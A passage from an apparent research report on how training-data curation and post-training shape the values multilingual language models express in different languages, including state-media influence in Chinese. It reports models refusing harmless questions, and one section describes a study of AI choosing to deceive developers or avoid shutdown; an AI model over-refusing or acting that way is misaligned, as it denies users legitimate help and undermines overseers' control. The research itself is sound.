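Cross-lingual transfer counteracts the influence of local text. A multilingual model uses the same internal weights for all its languages, so a position it learns from English can also appear in Italian. Similar answers in different languages could reflect transfer or separate opinions that happen to agree, so Weeber and colleagues tested for transfer directly. They trained two models further on English party manifestos, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to push them left or right. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages tested, even though the new training was only in English.

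A very simplified formula shows the consequence for curation:

visible difference = w × difference in the text

Here w is how much a model's position in a language depends on text in that language, from 0 to 1. If two corpora differ by 30 points in their support for a policy and w is 0.2, the answers will differ by only 6 points, which many of these tests would miss. So a heavily skewed corpus could have little effect on the answers. Nobody knows w for the small languages with the most skewed corpora. Weeber and colleagues studied five closely related European languages with plenty of text, and transfer between languages may be stronger or weaker for Amharic.

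### Post-training

Developers can also create or hide differences after pretraining. Zahraei and colleagues examined refusals, which result largely from post-training. The post-trained chat models in their study refused 24% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and 12% of harmless ones. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three successive stages of post-training. The answers it did give were no less accurate at the end than at the start.

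The researchers then estimated what the models would have answered if they had not refused. Even as a model begins to write a refusal, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including the numbers of the answer options. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of those numbers to add up to one and calculated the average answer. On sensitive questions, the closeness of these hidden answers to the surveys was 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The hidden answers were closer in 19 of 23 post-trained models. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that post-training blocks a fairly accurate answer the model has already formed. They could also switch refusals on and off by altering the model's internal activity.

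The evidence that a veto exists is stronger than the evidence that it blocks better answers. The gap between the two averages is less than 0.03, and they cover different sets of questions and countries, so the refused questions may simply have been easier to get right. The gap also comes from 29 questions and did not appear in a broader set of 222. A veto does not explain every mismatch either. Of the 29 questions, 11 fitted the pattern of a blocked answer. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but differed from the surveys. Those nine are better candidates for an effect of training text.

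The refusals complicate comparisons between languages, and which language has more of them depends on the prompt. A model refused less in the local language than in English when the researchers asked it to imagine being from the country, but more when they asked how an average person there would answer.

Post-training data may also contain less about particular cultures. Sahu and colleagues tagged 5.6 million examples from pretraining and later stages and counted how many had cultural content:

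| Dataset | Used for | Tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences between answers | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions written by people in many languages | 68% |

The large instruction and reasoning sets contain a lot of mathematics, which rarely mentions a culture. The Aya Dataset shows that post-training data can contain as much cultural content as web pages if people from many countries write it. Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in the share of cultural content from stage to stage, but the share is higher in the preference data than in the instruction set before it.

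The size of the drop is also uncertain. The researchers tagged whole pages for pretraining but only the prompts for post-training, assuming that a cultural prompt leads to a cultural answer. A request for a wedding speech counts as non-cultural even if the answer describes a white dress and a church. A long page also has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line prompt does. The CulturaX sample contained 100,000 English pages and 10,000 from each other language, so 65% is not the share in the data a model would be trained on.

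The human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The label also covers food, holidays and names, so a page can be cultural without taking a moral position. The study shows that post-training draws on very different material from pretraining. Although it also tried training a model with these tags, it doesn't show how much this difference changes a model's values in any language.

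### What a difference between languages can show

A difference that survives new translations and repeated runs shows that something about the model depends on the language. To narrow down the cause, a researcher has to look for further signs:

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Wording of the test | The difference changes with a new translation |
| Poor comprehension | It shrinks as models get better at the language |
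| Post-training | It is absent in the base model and present in the chatbot |
| What people write | Models share it even if their developers filtered the web differently |
| Curation | It changes when a developer filters the same crawl differently and keeps everything else the same |

Most of the studies here provide evidence on the first two rows, and a few on the third. None tested the last one. One audit compared models' answers with media freedom in 37 countries. Comparing answers with a feature of each country helps a little, but that feature affects both what people write and what the pipeline keeps.

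Finding no difference between languages is just as ambiguous. A model may give the same answers in two languages whose corpora have very different source mixes, because most of its positions come from English data or because post-training has evened them out. Outsiders can't resolve this ambiguity for closed models such as GPT-5.2, since they have neither the pretraining data nor the base model.

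## Does a language's training text cause the values expressed in it?

The most direct test is to change a model's training text, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. Few researchers have done this for moral or political positions, because training is expensive and companies keep their data secret. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether governments that control their country's media also influence how models answer in that country's language. It combines one training experiment with five studies of existing data and models, and most of its evidence is about China.

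### Official wording on ordinary websites

The researchers began with two collections of Chinese news. One had about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the wording of these articles in the 189 million Chinese pages of CulturaX, using a standard measure of overlap:

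similarity = Σ a(i)·b(i) ÷ (√Σ a(i)² × √Σ b(i)²)

Here a(i) and b(i) are how many times a five-word run, i, appears on the web page and in the article. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. If no run repeats within either text, a 1,000-run page that shares 150 runs with a 400-run article scores 0.24, so copying a few paragraphs is enough. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

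About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus, matched. Among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12.2% of the matched pages were on a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of the state news agency, a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matched pages combine several pieces of content, and only part of the page overlaps with an official article, so they are not reprints. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet. Deduplication leaves most such passages in place.

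The audit of state media in FineWeb2 attributed only 0.2% of Chinese pages to state outlets because it searched by web address, which misses passages that a search by wording would find on unlisted sites. In CulturaX, matched pages make up 1.64% of the Chinese text, and 12.2% of that share is on known government and news sites, which is also about 0.2% of the Chinese text. The two studies used different corpora and lists of sites, so the close agreement is partly luck.

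Searching by wording also misses some text published by the state. Government and court websites supply 1.65% of Chinese CulturaX pages, about as many as the wording search matched, but at most an eighth of those pages can be among the matches. A city's notice about parking permits, for example, is unlikely to repeat an article about a party congress. Neither method counts all the text the state has influenced, and neither can count the critical pages that censors removed.

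In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, the researchers say that state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia in a typical training set. That figure compares pages from any site that match official wording with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text by wording too, they got a fairer ratio of about 12.

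### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete official phrases from memory. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the official articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the model's ending into the real one.

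The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases, many of which seem to be boilerplate such as copyright disclaimers. The official phrases were also harder to guess. In CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the official ones.

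Waight and colleagues attribute the result to how often official phrases are repeated. But in CulturaX, the dataset they used, the typical ordinary opening appeared 3,469 times and the typical official one only 89 times. Their explanation is therefore strongest if the companies' training data repeats official text more than CulturaX does, and outsiders can't check whether it does. The test is good evidence that the models trained on official text, but memorising a phrase about a party congress doesn't necessarily change a model's answers about the party.

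### Three kinds of Chinese text

To test the effect on answers, the researchers used Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data. They continued the pretraining of separate copies on three sets of documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
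- general Chinese pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding any that overlapped with the official articles.

They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions, mostly in English. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 Chinese questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system with those of a base version trained only on the instructions.

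After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made answers more pro-government, but to a lesser extent. The table summarises the answers to one question after training on 64,000 documents.

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
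| General web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. A slight change of tone in most answers could produce the same figure as a complete reversal, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately. Scripted news again produced the largest increase in favourable answers.

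The comparison between the two sets of news is the most informative part of the experiment because both come from state-controlled newspapers and cover similar subjects. The extra effect of scripted articles therefore probably comes from what they say about those subjects. But the subjects were matched loosely, using categories as broad as local politics, so some differences surely remain.

The general web pages contained almost no detectable official wording, but training on them also made the model more favourable to the government. Censorship could be the reason, if it had removed critical pages before crawlers could collect them. Chinese speakers may also write more favourably about China for other reasons. In either case, a model could give more pro-government answers in Chinese without training on scripted news.

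Training on scripted news had the strongest effect on answers in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. It had less effect in other languages, including English. By contrast, Weeber and colleagues' experiment with English party manifestos shifted a model's opinions almost equally in five European languages. Those languages share an alphabet and much vocabulary, and that experiment trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of ordinary text. Local text may therefore have more influence in languages with their own scripts, such as Amharic or Thai, although neither experiment tested this.

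Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The Chinese documents came last in training, and models tend to retain recent text better. Llama 2's training data also included little other Chinese text to dilute them. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, and commercial post-training is far more extensive than the experiment's 6,706 examples. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, produced similar results, but both models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers updated them with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and don't use it to estimate the effect in commercial models.

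### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If official text has a similar effect on commercial models, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt. The assistants judged that answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

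The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 69% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was bigger for the larger model from each company, so poor ability in Chinese alone doesn't explain it. The gap also appeared with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

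When prompted in Chinese, several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but not consistently about Britain or the United States. This would be expected if the models had absorbed the attitudes of Chinese media, which are friendlier to some governments than to others. It fits less well with the idea that models are more polite in Chinese.

A model's answers also depend heavily on its developer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both languages. Pretraining data and post-training could each explain some of the difference, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

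### Media freedom in 37 countries

In the final study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one country's media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

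In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the national language either differed little from those in English or tended slightly to be more critical. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

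A correlation between countries can have many explanations. Turkmen and Tajik, for example, have little text online as well as unfree media, and a model that is less fluent in a language might give vaguer and kinder answers in it. The researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. They also asked about the United States and China in each language, and those answers mostly didn't follow the same pattern. General vagueness is therefore a less likely explanation, because it should have affected answers about every country.

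The correlation still doesn't separate the effect of what people publish from the effect of what filters keep. A filter that favours edited news would probably increase the influence of state media most in languages with little independent news.

### The same tests on newer models

The companies had retired nearly all of these models by the time the paper came out in May 2026, so the researchers repeated the audits on newer ones. The companion website's *Cross-National Audit* lists nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of six language models judged most of the answers. GPT-5.5's answers in the national language were again more favourable where the media were less free, and the researchers report that their findings held overall.

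The new audit excludes questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original sent refusals to the judge. This affects DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the questions, more than GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%. The excluded questions may well be the most sensitive ones.

Newer models also completed more of the official phrases from memory, according to the website's *Memorization Evidence*. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. An answer now counts as a match if the expected ending appears anywhere in it, so longer answers are more likely to match.

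These updates answer the objection that the audits covered only old models. But the newest model in the training experiment, which provides the project's only direct evidence of cause, is still Llama 3.1.

### Changing the text from the start of training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of adding text at the end by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI systems. Web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI that deceives people or seizes power, and the researchers suspected that models learn to behave this way from it. All the training was in English, so the experiment can show whether text shapes behaviour but not whether it does so unevenly across languages.

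The researchers compared four models. The baseline learned from 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality material. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other pages to fill the gap. The other two models learned from the baseline's text plus about 1% artificial documents. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems facing the same temptations and behaving well.

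The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents per question for each of the two models. The researchers wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

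| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Changing about 1% of the text cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and the effect extended to situations the added documents didn't cover. A model that ignored the content of the questions would score 50%, so the 45% baseline was close to guessing, and the 51% result is weak evidence on its own. The drop to 9% is much too large to be explained by guessing.

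Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. All four models received the same instruction and preference training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3. When a prompt then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline scored 34% and the model trained with good examples scored 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the safety examples in this post-training were mostly about misuse and toxic requests. Examples aimed at deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap further.

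Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline did after post-training. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it. So a filter's effect on a base model isn't a reliable guide to its effect on the finished chatbot, or even to the direction of that effect.

Tice and colleagues also measured the effect of the timing of the added text. Using good examples throughout training gave a score of 13.2% after post-training, without the special prompt. Adding about a tenth as many tokens, only in the last 1% of training, gave 15.2%. A late document therefore seems to have much more effect than an early one, although part of the difference may arise because each extra document has less effect than the one before. These results support the suspicion that Waight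 and colleagues' experiment exaggerates the effect of each article, but they also show that text spread throughout training can have a large effect.

Of these experiments, the one with the filtered model comes closest to testing a curation step. A blocklist alone lowered the misalignment score by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. But the blocklist was designed to remove the same subject that the test questions were about. A general filter against short or informal pages would slightly change the coverage of many subjects, so its effect on any one moral question would probably be smaller. The training also used only one random seed, and learning to imitate descriptions of AI may work differently from picking up writers' views on divorce.

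### Similar politics in differently filtered corpora

Even if text shapes values, different pipelines may produce text with much the same politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found some evidence of this in English text. They sampled the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning.

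| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct, sample answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 6.28 |
| Dolci Instruct, preferences | Olmo 3, post-training | 4.46 |

Among documents with a leaning, 64% were left-leaning in Dolma 3 and 62% in Dolmino 3, even though the developers had filtered Dolmino 3 much more strictly for quality. The Pile was at 72%. Ceron and colleagues then calculated each dataset's stance on eight issues, such as migration and the environment, as

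stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

The pretraining datasets contained very similar stances on the eight issues, and the researchers suggest that differences in curation may have little effect on a corpus's overall politics. This is the best evidence against a large effect of curation on values, but it may not apply to smaller languages. English has so much political writing that a filter can remove most of it and still leave every side well represented. In a language with a few thousand political pages, removing one forum or newspaper could change the balance.

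The stances in the data also correlated with the models' own, at 0.88 across the eight issues. The researchers measured the models' stances much as Weeber and colleagues did, by repeatedly asking about policy statements. Most base models already had the same stances, which suggests that the stances don't come only from post-training. If the correlation has one data point per issue, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. A language model also labelled the documents, and any leanings it shares with the tested models could strengthen the correlation.

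### When more text doesn't help

In some cases, the way a language is written matters as much as what people write in it. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested how well models handle 58,086 names of places, foods, people and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. Llama 3.3 picked out place names from Arabic text with 81% accuracy for Arab places and 96% for Western ones. In English text, its accuracy was 99% for Arab places and almost 100% for Western ones.

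*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that OLMo-7B produced more memorised foods and clothing for cultures that appear often in its training data. But rarity in the data does not fully explain why models struggle with Arab names. Naous and Xu found that models also struggled with some of the most common ones, which appear over a million times in mC4. Many of these are also ordinary Arabic words, such as makloube, a dish whose name means "flipped". Words shared with Persian or Urdu caused errors too, as did the way models split Arabic text into tokens.

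These tests measure recognition and don't directly measure values, but they show that a model can favour Western examples in Arabic even when its data contains plenty of Arab ones. If a model gives Western-sounding advice in Arabic, a better mix of sources might not be enough to change that advice.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes one curation step in several languages and then measures the model's values in each. Waight and colleagues changed the text in one language, but they added documents instead of changing a filter. Tice and colleagues tested a filter, but only in English. An experiment across several languages could use the unfiltered version of FineWeb2 and one existing quality classifier that covers many languages.

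It would need at least two languages, such as Turkish, which has plenty of varied text, and a smaller language whose corpus is mostly news or scripture. For each one, the researchers would train three versions of a multilingual model:

| Version | Text in the language being tested | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Random pages from the unfiltered corpus | Baseline |
| B | Pages that the quality classifier keeps | Shows the full effect of the filter |
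| C | Random pages, in the same source mix as version B | Shows the effect of the source mix alone |

Every version would have the same amount of text in each language, and the text in all other languages would stay the same. Native speakers would first remove spam and mislabelled pages from a sample, to check that A and C contain the language. Version C uses the method that Wettig and colleagues applied to English benchmarks. It is included because version B might answer differently just because its text is cleaner. If C differs from A in the same way that B does, the source mix is the likely cause.

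The researchers would then ask each base model about subjects on which the sources plausibly disagree, such as religious education or the duties of children. They would use several wordings written by native speakers, then repeat the questions after identical post-training. If V is the share of answers that support a position, the effect of the filter in language l is

effect(l) = V(l, version B) − V(l, version A)

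and the unevenness between two languages is effect(1) − effect(2). Suppose that filtering lowers support for religious education from 60% to 50% in the smaller language and from 60% to 58% in Turkish. The effects are −10 and −2 points, so the same filter has shifted the model's position by 8 points more in the smaller language.

Detecting such a difference would take repeated training runs, because models trained on the same data with different random seeds also give somewhat different answers. The unevenness depends on four measurements. If each varies independently by a standard deviation of s between seeds, and the researchers train n models of each version, then

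standard error = s × √(4 ÷ n)

With a standard deviation of s = 3 points across n = 3 seeds, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so only differences of roughly 7 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. With 12 seeds, that threshold falls to about 3.5 points. With a single seed, researchers could easily mistake chance for an effect of curation, or miss a real effect.

The experiment would take a lot of computing time, but not a prohibitive amount. Two languages can share version A, so the design needs five models, or 15 training runs if each model is trained with three seeds. At the model size that Tice and colleagues used, a run takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI processor, so the total is about 300,000 hours. Changing the text only in the last tenth of training would save most of that time, because the runs could share their earlier stages, but it would probably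 exaggerate the effect.

If the filter appeared to have no effect on values, transfer from English might be hiding a real difference between the two source mixes. Training another set of models on Turkish alone would test for this. The smaller language probably has too little text for the same test, even though its source mix is the most likely to be skewed.

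## Which curation practices would shape values more evenly?

A team that wants to treat languages evenly in its corpus has to decide what should be equal. It could apply the same rule to every language, such as one minimum quality score. It could represent each language's writers with equal care, which may require different rules for different languages. Or it could aim for the same core behavior in every language, so that the model is as honest and careful in Amharic as in English, even if its behavior differs in other ways. A practice that serves one of these aims can work against another.

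### One cutoff, one retention rate or one source mix

Suppose two languages, A and B, have 1,000 crawled pages each. In both, 400 pages are edited text, such as news and reference articles, and 600 are conversation from forums and comment sections. A quality classifier scores each page as high, middle or low. Its training data included fewer examples of B than of A, so it gives B's pages lower scores.

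| Score | A: edited | A: conversation | B: edited | B: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Middle | 120 | 180 | 105 | 45 |
| Low | 100 | 400 | 250 | 550 |

Three reasonable rules select different pages:

| Rule | Pages kept in A | Share that is conversation | Pages kept in B | Share that is conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only high scores | 200 | 10% | 50 | 10% |
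| Keep the best 20% of pages | 200 | 10% | 200 | 25% |
| Keep the best 20% of each kind of page | 200 | 60% | 200 | 60% |

A single score cutoff gives both languages the same mix of page types but leaves B with a quarter as much text as A. Equal retention evens out the amount of text but leaves B with far more conversation than A. Selecting within each page type equalises both the amount and the mix, but 70 of B's 200 pages then have low scores, while none of A's do.

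A single rule for every language is easy to apply, and outsiders can check that the team followed it. Nobody has to decide what a Hausa corpus ought to contain. But the same rule can affect languages very differently. For *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) cleaned mC4 by raising the language identification threshold from 70% to 95% for every language. This removed 6.1% of all documents, but 86% of those labelled Welsh, 85% of those labelled Sindhi and 84% of those labelled Luxembourgish. A check of several hundred examples found clearly fewer errors afterwards, so much of the removed text was probably mislabelled. The check doesn't show how much real Welsh was also removed.

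Choosing whose writing to include with equal care in every language would teach a model the views of a wider range of speakers. In Welsh, for example, it would learn from more than the people who write in a textbook style. But developers would then need a target mix of sources, and no target is neutral, since people who post on forums aren't a random sample of a language's speakers. Keeping more forum threads would probably also lower benchmark scores, because filters that remove such text tend to raise them.

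The case for equal core conduct is that nobody should get a less honest answer about a medicine because they asked in Amharic. But deciding what belongs in the core is difficult. If English-speaking developers decide alone, they may treat their own customs as universal.

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes software that gives each chatbot answer, in Arabic or English, one score for harmlessness and another for fit with norms widely shared in Arab societies. An answer that calls frog meat a safe delicacy would score well on harmlessness and badly on cultural fit. Developers can set a separate minimum for each score, so they could keep the harmlessness minimum the same across languages and let the cultural one vary.

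On over 1,000 sensitive test prompts, the software's cultural scores differed from human scores by 0.79 points on average, about as much as human scores differed from one another. But the "widely shared" norms are those of a majority. The topics include gender roles and the representation of minorities, and Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately left out differences between Arab communities. A dissenting Moroccan or Egyptian view could therefore count as a poor cultural fit. The method also filters only answers and does not change the training data.

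### When the web itself is censored

Matching the source mix to the web as the crawler found it is the most obvious target, but it would preserve the effects of censorship. Suppose that half of a country's pages about a government policy support it and half oppose it, and that censors delete 80% of the critical pages. Of every 100 pages, 50 supportive and 10 critical ones remain, so only 17% of the pages a crawler can collect are critical.

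In Waight and colleagues' training experiment, even general Chinese web pages made a model more favourable to the Chinese government, which suggests that uneven values across languages are a practical problem. Publishers that block crawlers also leave gaps in the training data.

A team could match its data to opinion surveys, which don't depend on the web. But people in an unfree country may not answer surveys honestly, and a developer who selects pages by their opinions is making political choices. Adding text from exiles would restore some missing views, although people who leave a country may differ from those who stay. A more modest option is to keep the mix and document its gaps. Whoever post-trains the model would then know, for example, that state media supply 8.3% of FineWeb2's Turkmen pages, a figure reported by Li and colleagues.

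### Separate thresholds and native readers

Setting thresholds separately for each language is the best-tested alternative to a single rule. Penedo and colleagues found that it improved benchmark scores in most cases, and that once they had a formula, extending it to a thousand languages took little extra work. Idahl and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds. But benchmark scores don't measure whether a threshold discards mostly informal writing.

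Native speakers could check for this by reading what the software rejects. CommonLID's volunteers labelled real web pages, but only pages that existing tools had already found. A better test for the source mix would take a random sample of the pages that received a language's label and then fell below its threshold. If p is the share of these pages that are really in the language, and n is the number of pages in the sample, then

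margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 10% of the pages are truly in the language, a sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Reading the sample would take five hours at a minute a page. Comparing the sources of the genuine pages would require a larger sample, because only about 30 of the 300 would be in the language. This approach would also miss pages in the language that the software had labeled as another language.

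Local readers can check quality classifiers too. The largest attempt comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It started the project because filtering by educational value works well in English but may not work in other languages (*FineWeb2-C*, 2024). Volunteers read FineWeb2 pages in a language they know, rate how educational each page is, and flag pages that are malformed or in the wrong language. By July 2025, 466 people had submitted 58,188 ratings, according to the dataset's description (Hugging Face, *fineweb-c*).

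The ratings are spread unevenly across languages. Spanish had 38 raters and French 28, and each reached the target of 1,000 rated pages. Indonesian had 29 rated pages and Bengali 15. Somali had 11, as did Toki Pona, an invented language. Swahili isn't in the list. Of the 28 languages that reached 1,000 pages, seven had only one rater. One volunteer supplied every rating for Bavarian, Palatine German and Middle High German, and nearly all of those for Old High German.

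A classifier trained on one person's ratings learns that person's taste, and measuring disagreement requires a second reader. Hugging Face no longer actively runs the volunteer rating project, although people can still add ratings. Unpaid work evidently attracts enough people in some languages but not in others, so a developer who relies on it would improve the filters mainly in languages with many volunteers. Paying three readers to rate the same 1,000 pages in each language would cost little compared with training a large model.

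Better raters also wouldn't settle whether educational value is the right standard for Bosnian pages. The volunteers judged pages by that standard, so a Bosnian reader might well give the thread about religion in schools the same low score as an English-trained classifier. Local ratings can show whether a classifier applies the standard correctly in Bosnian. To test the standard itself, the project would need to ask something else, such as whether the page contains a view or experience that a model of the language should know about. This is a proposal, and the dataset's description includes no test of how even the existing ratings affect a model's answers.

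### Limits on any one source

A team could also limit how much of a corpus comes from one publisher or one kind of site. To reduce a source's share from s to a limit of c, it would keep this fraction of the source's pages:

kept fraction = c × (1 − s) ÷ (s × (1 − c))

Here are three cases, two of which use shares from the audit of FineWeb2:

| Corpus and source | Share now | Limit | Source's pages kept | Corpus lost |
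|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur, state media | 17.8% | 5% | 24% | 13% |
| Invented small language, scripture | 80% | 20% | 6% | 75% |
| Chinese, state media | 0.2% | 5% | All | None |

The limit is practical in Uyghur, but in the invented language it removes three quarters of the text, which may reduce the model's basic fluency more than it improves balance. The developer could repeat the remaining text, but that also has drawbacks.

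In the Chinese case, a limit based on web addresses would miss the official wording that Waight and colleagues detected on ordinary sites. A limit on copied passages would catch more, but developers would need to search the whole corpus for them.

Curators also have to decide which sources to group together. In Hausa, a limit on all state media would remove mostly public broadcasting. A limit on only state-controlled outlets would depend on a rating that can change from year to year, as it did for Voice of America's parent agency in 2025.

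No study in this report trained a model both with and without a source limit. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues gave models news articles along with each question. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. For a question about Crimea in Russian, the model was given only Russian state media in one condition. In the other, the articles came from a pool that also included Ukrainian state media.

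Each of the four models answered more consistently across languages when given pooled articles than when given one country's articles, whether the articles came from English-language or domestic media. The gaps between languages were largest when models were given articles from a single country's English-language outlets, which mainly address foreigners. Pooling did not make the answers more accurate, since answers based on pooled articles agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. All four models date from 2024, and giving a model an article just before it answers may affect it differently from training it on that article.

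### Giving small languages more weight

UniMax, the language-sampling method that limits how often data is repeated, divides the training budget one language at a time, starting with the smallest. If an equal share would exceed the repeat limit for a language, that language gets only what the limit allows, and UniMax divides the rest among the remaining languages.

The table compares UniMax with temperature sampling at τ = 3.33, a common setting in older multilingual models. The example uses four invented languages, a budget of 200 billion characters and a limit of five passes.

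| Text available (billions of characters) | UniMax | Passes | Temperature sampling | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 70 | 1.4 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 0.07 | 110 | 0.11 |

With a budget of 200 billion characters for four languages, an equal share would be 50 billion each. Reaching that share would take 25 passes through the smallest language's text, so UniMax limits it to five passes, or 10 billion characters. The second-smallest language reaches its limit at 50 billion, and the other two split the remaining 140 billion. Temperature sampling gives more to the largest language than UniMax does and also repeats the smallest one more often.

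The repeats matter more at full scale. Training on a trillion tokens at the same temperature would repeat the data for the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues found that repetition made larger models worse at predicting new text in Yoruba, because they had begun to memorise the training text. UniMax avoided the problem and outperformed temperature sampling on multilingual benchmarks, including TyDi QA, for which native speakers of each language wrote the questions. There is good evidence that UniMax improves capability, and it takes no extra compute to run.

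Raising a language's weight in the training data has an uncertain effect on values, because it leaves the mix of sources within that language unchanged. With more local text, the model may rely less on English for its positions in that language, which would make any skew in the local corpus more visible. It would therefore make sense to correct the source mix first, although nobody has compared the two orders.

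Adding more languages to a dataset doesn't fix the unevenness either. Sahu and colleagues added languages one at a time, from largest to smallest, and counted the places mentioned in pages with cultural content. The number of places kept rising, but the share of cultural content levelled off, and a few countries still dominated.

### Tags for place and culture

Developers usually strip a page's web address before training, so the model gets no direct label of where a text came from. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested the effect of keeping the address. They trained models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. For some models, they put each article's web address, country and continent before its text. They trained others on the same articles without these tags.

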